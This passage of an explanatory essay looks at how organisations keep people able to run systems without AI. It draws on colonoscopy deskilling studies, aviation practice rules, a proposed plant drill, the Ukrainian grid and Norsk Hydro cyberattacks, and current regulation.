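In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

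Their unaided detection rate dropped from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The Polish clinics had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months, so comparing rates before and after cannot show how much of the fall AI caused. If such a group's rate had dropped from 28 to 25 percent, only about half of the Polish fall would be due to AI.

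Other things also changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was only 25.3 percent, lower than the unaided rate before the clinics had AI, though chance could explain the difference. Either the AI made doctors less careful in general, or something else about the patients or the work had changed.

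Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The women's rate might have fallen anyway, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two clinics that started with the highest rates.

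The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who has come to expect the AI's help may look less carefully on a day without it but still be able to find adenomas when trying hard. That doctor might recover within days of losing the AI for good, whereas one who has forgotten how to search would need retraining.

### Later studies of the same question

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

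| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, almost none of the improvement lasted once the AI was removed.

These results differ from the Polish ones but don't rule them out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. If expecting the AI's help makes doctors less attentive, the effect may disappear once they stop using it. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so experience gained along the way could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of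 the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital in Japan that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital, that no beginners took part, and that the research team included developers of the AI.

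A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter little. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could also explain this. If the letter is right, though, a clinic could record a steady detection rate while its doctors got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

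*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. None of the three colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which half the doctors would start with AI and half without, and the two groups would then swap. Any seasonal change or shift in patients would affect both groups, and tests after each stage could show whether a loss lasts.

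### Learning from the AI, and never learning without it

Training with AI may give beginners skills that they keep when they work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who trained with AI and three who trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more sessile growths, which are flat and easy to miss, and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking.

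The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. The result could therefore be due to one group having three slightly better or more careful doctors. The explanation is still plausible, because a trainee who overlooks a growth and then sees the AI mark it gets immediate feedback, which is how Bainbridge thought people learn such skills.

An AI that does the whole job gives learners less feedback. A new operator at Yokkaichi can watch how the AI moves the valves, but never sees the level swing after a poor adjustment of their own. The trainee doctors also did at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision, so their results are weak evidence about people who have never done the work themselves.

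Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Suppose a plant has 20 operators who learned to run the column by hand. Each year two of them retire, and the plant hires two who have only worked with the AI. After five years, half of the staff have never run the column by hand, and after ten years none of the staff has ever done so, even if nobody has forgotten anything. A refresher course would not be enough, because the new operators never learned the skill.

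### Ways to keep in practice

The simplest remedy is for operators to do some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. If an operator at Yokkaichi took over for one hour in eight, the AI's steam saving would drop from 40 to 35 percent. Some operators might welcome this. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

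In medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors who leave one task to AI may use their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. Their letter has the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

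Separate records are useful for a whole hospital but much less useful for one doctor. Reliably detecting a fall like the Polish one takes about 800 colonoscopies in each period, and a doctor who did ten a month without AI would need almost seven years to do that many. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would give an answer sooner, although they may concentrate harder during a test than on a normal working day.

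Simulators let people practise handling rare faults without endangering anyone. Bainbridge says a basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Since no simulator can include faults that its designers don't know about, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of responses to particular faults. The engineers at Yokkaichi already had a simulator for training the AI. Operators could use it too, but if it represents the column wrongly, the operators and the AI will learn the same mistake.

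People can also practise during normal work by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Once an hour, an operator could write down the valve settings they would choose and then compare them with the AI's. This takes a few minutes, doesn't reduce steam output, and creates a record of how well people judge the process unaided. It exercises diagnosis more than hand control, because the operator doesn't move the valves. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that techniques that force people to think for themselves might help, but they present this as an idea to test in trials.

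Finally, the plant needs enough people. Suppose each manual adjustment takes three minutes. One column then needs 12 minutes of work an hour, which one operator can easily do. Six columns would need 72 minutes an hour, so even a highly skilled operator could not keep up, and practice alone would not help. The plant could call in a second operator or shut down two columns, which would cut the work to 48 minutes an hour and leave the operator some time to think. Either plan can work if the managers make it before the AI fails.

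### Aviation's rules on manual flying

Aviation has required recent practice for decades, but many of its rules count flights regardless of how much of the flying the pilot did. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots may fly alone in visual conditions after almost two years away from the controls, but may fly by instruments only after a gap of six months or less. The stricter limit reflects the finding that mental skills fade sooner than hand skills. US airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The pilots in the simulator study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none had practised navigating without the computer.

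In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration began encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A rule from the same year requires simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

These requirements cover several of the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found, but their study came too early to test the new training. It does give one reason for caution, because pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, so pilots learn how to respond to those but not how to investigate an unfamiliar failure.

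It is also hard to find out whether encouragement works. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The research on forgetting is a good reason to require practice, but it doesn't show that any particular rule requires enough of it. To find that out, regulators would need to record how much pilots practise each skill and compare how well they handle failures they have not rehearsed.

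### Running a plant for 72 hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would require a chemical plant to prove that its staff can run it safely for 72 hours without AI. The automatic shutdown system and the ordinary controls would stay on. The staff would lose only what the AI provides, such as valve settings, forecasts and alarm sorting.

The plant would first write down what should make staff stop trusting the AI. The proposal has three kinds of trigger:

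- **Trouble in the AI:** missing or corrupted data, behaviour outside its normal range, or adjustments that make the process swing.
- **Danger in the plant:** a confirmed leak, or a pressure or temperature close to the shutdown limit.
- **Human doubt:** advice that conflicts with what operators see, or a suspicion that someone has tampered with the AI.

Any one of these would be enough to switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. The operator at the controls could do this without asking anyone. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff would investigate but could not block an urgent safety decision. With such clear authority, the operators at Yokkaichi would not have needed to make their phone calls.

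The drill then measures how long the staff take to bring the plant under stable manual control. The proposal suggests 30 minutes as a possible target. The drill would also record the errors staff make without the AI and the share of staff who had taken part in a drill.

After a real failure, engineers would find the cause and check the AI's data and model before using it again. The AI would first return in advisory mode. Staff would keep running the plant and compare their decisions with its advice, which would test the AI and give them more practice.

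The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical example of what a discussion exercise might reveal. A distillation column has used AI for three years. When the AI begins to push the column too hard, the operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer, and one junior operator's only experience of running it without the AI comes from training slides.

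The proposal does not show that 72 hours is the right length for the exercise. The length should depend on how long the plant might need to repair or replace its AI, which could take weeks if there were a cyberattack. Three days has an advantage over a half-hour exercise because it covers nine eight-hour shifts, so it will reveal whether the plant relies on one gifted operator.

One successful drill is weak evidence. By the statistics used earlier for failure-free trials, even ten successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 26 percent. The plant would need about 30 successful drills in a row to support the one-in-ten failure rate used for the column's operator. An announced drill also doesn't test whether anyone notices the failure, so the plant would still need simulator tests with hidden faults, which are much cheaper to repeat.

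### The cost and risk of live drills

A drill on a working system can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew was practising an approach with two engines throttled back when the plane crashed near New Orleans, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Pilots now practise engine failures mostly in simulators.

Suppose dangerous events on the column happen once a year when people run it by hand, instead of once in ten years. A yearly 72-hour drill would then cause about 0.008 events a year. During the drill the operator is controlling the column and can't also count as an independent safeguard, so only the shutdown system and the relief valve remain. If each fails one time in 100, the drills add about 0.8 bursts per million years, which nearly doubles the original estimate of one per million years.

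A second operator who watches a separate gauge and can cut off the steam would reduce the added risk to about 0.08 per million, if that person fails one time in ten. Skipping the drills could add more risk than running them, because if operators without practice missed half of all dangerous events instead of a tenth, the column would burst five times as often as in the original estimate. The drills are worth their risk if they prevent that decline. One drill a year may not be enough, since the pilots in the 1971 experiment lost mental skills within four months.

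The lost production can be modest. Three days of manual control would raise the column's yearly steam use by about half a percent and add the cost of extra staff. Plants can reduce the risk by starting with short drills in calm conditions and agreeing in advance when to stop. They should also leave every independent safeguard switched on.

In medicine, having doctors practise without AI puts patients at risk. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. If the AI were also unavailable for another 50 colonoscopies, and practice prevented a six-point fall in the detection rate during those, doctors would find adenomas in only three more patients. To make up for the other five,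 practice would also have to help doctors find adenomas that the AI missed in about 0.6 percent of the remaining 850 patients.

The best way to keep doctors in practice depends on how much the AI helps them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies on US veterans, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. But in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres where doctors already found many adenomas, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate, and the additional adenomas were mostly tiny. Patients at such centres would lose little if doctors held some sessions without AI. Where the AI helps a lot, doctors can instead practise on recorded examinations, or work without the AI while a second doctor watches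 with it on and points out anything missed before the examination ends.

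## Designing systems that people can run without the AI

Drills can only preserve abilities that people already have, so they cannot prepare a plant's staff to take over a task that no person could do. Engineers therefore have to decide what they will let depend on an AI before they install it. A cautious rule is that safety should not depend on an AI function that neither people nor an independent non-AI device can replace.

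The rule only limits how much harm can follow when an AI fails, so the AI can still do things that people can't.

### What counts as a replacement

A replacement can be much worse at the job than the AI, as long as it brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there, before anyone is hurt:

time to notice + time to act < time until harm

If the column's operators need seven minutes in total to respond, they can take over from the AI when the pressure rises slowly, but only a device such as the shutdown system is quick enough when it rises fast.

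Safety depends on an AI if losing it, or getting bad commands from it, would make accidents more frequent than the owner can tolerate. A plant can become dependent in this way without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose the column would burst once in a million years without the AI, just meeting its target, and the AI's early warnings halve that rate. Losing the AI would only return the rate to the target. But if the company uses the improvement to justify testing the shutdown system half as often, that system will fail about twice as often when needed. The column will still meet its target while the AI works, but if the AI is lost, it will burst about twice as often as the target allows.

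The rule does not cover lost production, so a company may accept that its column stops whenever the AI stops. On a power grid or in a hospital, whatever replaces the AI has to keep part of the service running.

### A column and a hospital ward

Engineers can apply the rule by listing each task the AI does and asking who or what else could do it. This comparison uses an imaginary ward where 30 patients wear sensors and an AI reads the measurements.

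| Without the AI | Distillation column | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| People do it as well | Planning the next shift's output | Allocating beds |
| People do it more slowly or with simple tools | Adjusting the two valves | Checking pulse, breathing and blood pressure |
| People cannot do it | Detecting a deposit in the relief valve's pipe from faint patterns in hundreds of readings | Predicting from similar patterns that a patient will get worse within hours |

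The functions in the last row become dangerous if an organization drops or cuts back older checks because the AI makes them seem unnecessary. For example, a plant whose AI detects deposits might stop its scheduled pipe inspections, or a hospital might cut its nurses' rounds.

Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to check each of a ward's 30 patients, so a round takes two and a half hours. Rounds every four hours take about 63 percent of one nurse's time, day and night. Once an AI monitors the patients, the hospital cuts the rounds to one every 12 hours, which takes 21 percent. If the AI then fails, the ward immediately needs another 42 percent of a nurse's time to return to the old schedule. Without it, the ward could check only 10 of the patients every four hours, and the hospital can't send the other 20 home. The hospital could keep a list of staff to call in, stop admitting patients or move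 some to other wards, but it needs to arrange these things in advance.

Whether people can do a job also depends on the equipment. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the valves only about every 15 minutes because the level drifted slowly. An engineer who trusts an AI to hold the level steady might design the next column to hold a tenth as much liquid, which would be cheaper to build. The level would then drift about ten times as fast, and an operator would have to adjust the valves every 90 seconds. If each adjustment takes three minutes, even a well-trained operator couldn't run that column by hand.

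### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The best-known test of manual fallback on a power grid came on 23 December 2015, when attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The companies were not using AI, but the attackers sent harmful commands through the companies' own control systems, as a badly faulty AI could also do.

For CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government team interviewed staff at the Ukrainian power companies, who said that the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other and that the intruders opened circuit breakers through the companies' own remote-control software. Reports differ on how many substations were affected. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) gives at least 27 but says the true number is probably higher. It was published by SANS, a security training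 institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on industrial cybersecurity, gives more than 50.

The attackers also targeted the backups. They locked operators out of their workstations, erased computers and overwrote the software in devices that passed commands to the substations. After that, even an operator with a working screen could not have closed the breakers from the control room. The attackers also set some emergency power supplies to switch off and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

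After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, staff had to restore substations by hand on site, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies affected, lost 30 substations for three hours, and SANS and E-ISAC report that the outages overall lasted several hours. Full automated control took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still running under constraints when the US team published its account two months later.

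If restoring power had depended on repairing the remote controls, the blackout might have lasted days or weeks. Nobody knows how fast the companies could have repaired them with no alternative, but the gap between hours and months is large enough to be good evidence that the ability to operate manually limited the damage. The main uncertainty is about the details of the attack, because the US team could not examine the technical evidence itself. SANS staff saw some of it and confirmed the core of the account.

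SANS and E-ISAC think automation also made the three companies attractive targets, because attackers could open so many of their breakers remotely. The crews could help only because the breakers also worked by hand.

Manual restoration takes people as well as equipment. Suppose 50 substations are down, and a crew needs half an hour to drive to each one and close its breakers. Ten crews would finish in two and a half hours. A company that kept its hand-operated breakers but only one crew would need 25 hours.

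### Aluminium without computers at Norsk Hydro

On 19 March 2019, ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. Hydro (2019) announced the same day that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. It reported no safety incidents.

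Hydro's five business areas lost very different amounts of output. Two days after the attack, the company reported that its energy, alumina and primary metal businesses were running normally and its rolling mills almost normally. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames, was at about half its normal capacity and partly supplying customers from stock. Its building products unit could not restart production until 26 March, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* reported that Extruded Solutions was back to 85 to 90 percent of its usual output by value. Operations were largely normal by the end of June.

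*Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*, from the commodity news service Argus Media, reports that sales volumes of extruded products were 8 percent lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. The attack affected the last 13 of the quarter's 90 days. Running at half capacity for all 13 would have reduced the quarter's output by about 7 percent. The drop in sales is roughly consistent with a loss of that size, although stock sales and changes in demand also affected sales volumes.

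The manual work lasted far longer than a typical drill. On 12 April, more than three weeks after the attack, Hydro's primary metal and rolled products businesses were still producing normally with extra manual work. Keeping production going matters most in smelting, because molten metal can solidify in the cells and wreck them if a smelter stops for too long. But staff had to put in a lot of extra effort, and invoicing and financial reporting fell behind. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* put the cost for the year at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner, and its later summary, *Cyber attack*, gives about 800 million.

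These are the company's own reports, and they don't show that Extruded Solutions was worse at manual work than the other businesses. The ransomware may have done more damage there. The case does show that large factories can keep running for weeks after losing much of their computer support, if staff still know how to do the work and the machines still accept commands from people. We can infer little from it about a plant that normally depends on an AI for control, if nobody can do what the AI does.

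### Functions that no person can perform

People already rely on machines that do what no human can, and are often safer for it. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, which makes them more agile. If an error in the angle of the nose doubles every 0.2 seconds, one degree grows to eight in the 0.6 seconds a pilot takes to react, so only a computer can correct it in time.

On the power grid, protective relays detect a short circuit and open the breakers within about a tenth of a second. If a person took ten seconds, the same current would release about 100 times as much heat in the line. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure on a skidding wheel many times a second so the driver can still steer. The system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground has saved pilots who were unconscious.

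Giving up such functions because no person can perform them would cost lives. A rule that demanded a human substitute for everything would therefore be a bad one. The rule here is weaker, because it also accepts an independent non-AI device, and most of these examples satisfy it:

- **Anti-lock brakes.** If the electronics fail, the ordinary brakes normally still work. The driver may skid, but can still slow down.
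- **Grid relays.** A second relay can protect the same line. If both relays or the breaker fail, breakers further away open a moment later, which cuts off more customers but still isolates the fault.
- **Unstable aircraft.** Several flight computers run at once. The experimental X-29 of the 1980s had three digital computers with analogue ones behind them, so that a fault in the digital software would not leave it without control.

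The aircraft is the hardest case, because the pilot cannot bring it to a safe state without a computer. Its designers accept total dependence on automatic control and concentrate on making the computers reliable and diverse. But they can analyse a conventional flight controller in far more detail than a large neural network, so decades of success with verified controllers are weak evidence that it is safe to depend on an unverified AI. An AI could still fly such an aircraft if a verified controller were ready to take over in time to recover it.

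Other systems can stop safely or provide a reduced service when the AI fails, instead of handing over to a person. Nobody could coordinate a thousand vehicles travelling a few metres apart at motorway speed. If an AI doing this failed, each vehicle could use its own simple distance sensor to slow down and widen the gap to the one in front. The road would carry less traffic, but no person would have to do the AI's job. Engineers would still have to check that a whole fleet could slow or stop at once without causing harm, which is easy to overlook, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

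The rule is hardest to defend when an AI saves lives but nothing can take over if it fails and the system it runs cannot stop. Suppose such an AI prevents 100 deaths a year compared with the older method, but a total failure would kill 500 people. If it fails once every 20 years, failures cause an average of 25 deaths a year, so forbidding the AI would lead to 75 more deaths a year overall. If it fails once every five years, failures cause as many deaths as the AI prevents, and the benefit disappears.

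Nobody would know which of these rates was right before using the AI. Engineers would need 15 years without a total failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less than once in five years. This uncertainty is a good reason to treat the rule as a strong default, but not as absolute. Engineers who want an exception could start on a small scale, so that the worst failure would kill five people instead of 500, and keep the older method in working order until the AI's record supports wider use.

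### Cyber defence at machine speed

Automated attacks on a network can move faster than people can read the alerts. A defensive AI could block them within a second, but people can often stop a remote attack without matching its speed by cutting the connection.

Norsk Hydro isolated its plants, and a Ukrainian power company recovered by switching to manual operation and "essentially disconnecting infected workstations and servers", according to Insurance Journal (2016). SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to plan for shutting off whole sections of their networks and running by hand, and to rehearse cutting remote access quickly.

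A slow human response still allows more damage. Suppose an intruder opens the breakers at one substation every 30 seconds, and an operator takes five minutes to notice and pull the cable. The company loses ten substations, where an AI might have lost only one. But crews can close the breakers again, so the delay causes only hours of lost service. If one wrong command could destroy a generator, five minutes would be far too long, and the company would need a physical device that blocks the command.

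Disconnecting fails as a replacement when malicious software is already inside the system and set to act later. In Ukraine, the attackers seem to have had access for more than six months before they opened any breakers. Disconnecting also cannot repair devices whose software an attacker has overwritten, and it helps only if the system can run on its own. Operators can cut the column off from the internet with little harm if its controls are all on site. But a hospital that keeps its patient records on a distant server loses access to them when it disconnects, and a driverless taxi that needs a cloud connection may stop in the road.

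An AI's design can determine whether people can run the system without it. CISA and its partner agencies warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a persistent connection back into the plant. Staff can then cut the link and lose only the AI's advice.

An AI defender can also be wrong. If it can disconnect the plant, a false alarm will interrupt service, so the plant must be able to survive disconnection at any moment. It is sensible to let the AI cut the link but require a person to restore it, because a mistaken reconnection can let the attacker back in, which is worse than losing some service.

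### What authorities ask for

CISA and its partner agencies gave the most direct advice, in their guidance of 3 December 2025. They ask owners to ensure that every process with AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also ask owners to set thresholds for switching, for example when the AI's performance drops too low, and to include in their emergency procedures ways to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies want owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also advise almost categorically against letting language models make safety decisions.

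All of this is voluntary. The agencies describe tests of the AI in some detail, starting on equipment that is not in production, but they don't specify a drill for running the plant without it or how quickly staff must take over. The US team was stricter in its report on the Ukrainian attack, telling companies to "develop and exercise" plans for safe operation or shutdown after a breach, and to assume that the control system was actively working against them. An owner could usefully make the same assumption about an AI.

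The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but it has less to say about running without the AI. Two of its articles matter here, and both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- **Article 14** deals with human oversight. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.
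- **Article 15** deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

Article 14 requires a way to stop the AI, but does not require people who can take over its work. Article 15 lists backups as one option. Neither article requires anyone to test whether the service can run without the AI.

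These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants, so an AI like the one on the column might fall outside both articles.

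The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, has adopted a safety code for cargo ships that run autonomously or under remote control, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It sets goals, such as matching the safety of a conventional ship, and leaves designers to decide how to meet them. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

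Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board, according to *New international framework to regulate MASS* from IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters. But that responsibility does not ensure that anyone can intervene quickly. If a crewless ship loses its controls 200 nautical miles from port, a tug travelling at 12 knots needs almost 17 hours to reach it. Drafts of the code defined a "fallback state" as a condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its planned operating limits. However, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, relied on an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public, so it is unclear how strictly the adopted version requires owners to prove that the fallback works.

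| Text | What should happen if the AI or control system fails | Must anyone test running without it? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report on the Ukrainian attack | Safe operation or shutdown under a prepared plan | It recommends exercises | No |
| December 2025 guidance | A return to conventional automation or manual control | Not specified | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person can override the AI or stop it safely | Not specified | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 |
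| AI Act, Article 15 | The AI withstands faults, possibly with a backup | Not specified | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 |
| Autonomous ships code | The ship enters a fallback state, in drafts | Unclear | Not before 2032 |

The only clear recommendation to practise comes from a report on a cyberattack that did not involve AI. A regulator could require owners to hold regular timed drills without the AI, on the real system or a simulator.

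### Choices that keep the fallback possible

Most of these decisions are cheap when engineers first design a system and expensive afterwards.

**Manual controls belong at the equipment.** A handwheel on the column's steam valve and a pressure gauge beside it let an operator act when the network, the control room screens and the AI are all down. The Ukrainian crews could close their breakers because they had such controls. People also need information that does not come through the AI. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. Printed procedures and a recent printout of the valve settings cost almost nothing, and ransomware cannot encrypt them.

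Engineers should work out the least output that prevents harm, then check that the available people and simple controls can deliver it for as long as a repair might take. Stock can make up part of the shortfall from normal output. A plant that can make half its normal output by hand and has five days' normal output in storage can supply its customers in full for ten days. A hospital cannot store nursing care, so it needs staff it can call in or an agreement with another hospital. The estimate has to cover a failure that affects every site at once, because neighbouring plants with the same AI may need the same spare staff.

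**Operators should be able to switch off each AI feature separately.** CISA advises owners to state in their contracts when they can disable AI features, and to give the operator that control. If one switch controls the AI that saves steam, sorts the alarms and draws the operator's display, staff may hesitate to use it when the AI starts behaving strangely, because they would also lose their view of the plant. Engineers should test each switch after every software update, since a supplier could make an ordinary function depend on an AI feature without the owner noticing.

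A company can leave the previous controller installed and powered while it gathers experience with the AI. Suppose this costs £20,000 a year, and an AI failure without the old controller would cost £1 million in lost output. On money alone, the old controller is worth keeping if the chance of needing it is above 2 percent a year. The calculation is harder for safety, but the old equipment should stay at least until the company has tested another fallback. It also has to be kept in working order. A controller that nobody has tested, updated or found spare parts for in ten years may not start when staff need it, and if it is still connected to the network, it gives attackers another way in.

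Some changes are hard to reverse even if the company keeps every device. Engineers cannot make a smaller column drift slowly again, and a ship built without living quarters has nowhere for a crew to stay. Before approving a change like this, engineers should ask whether the system could still reach a safe state without the AI, using only the people and devices that would be left.
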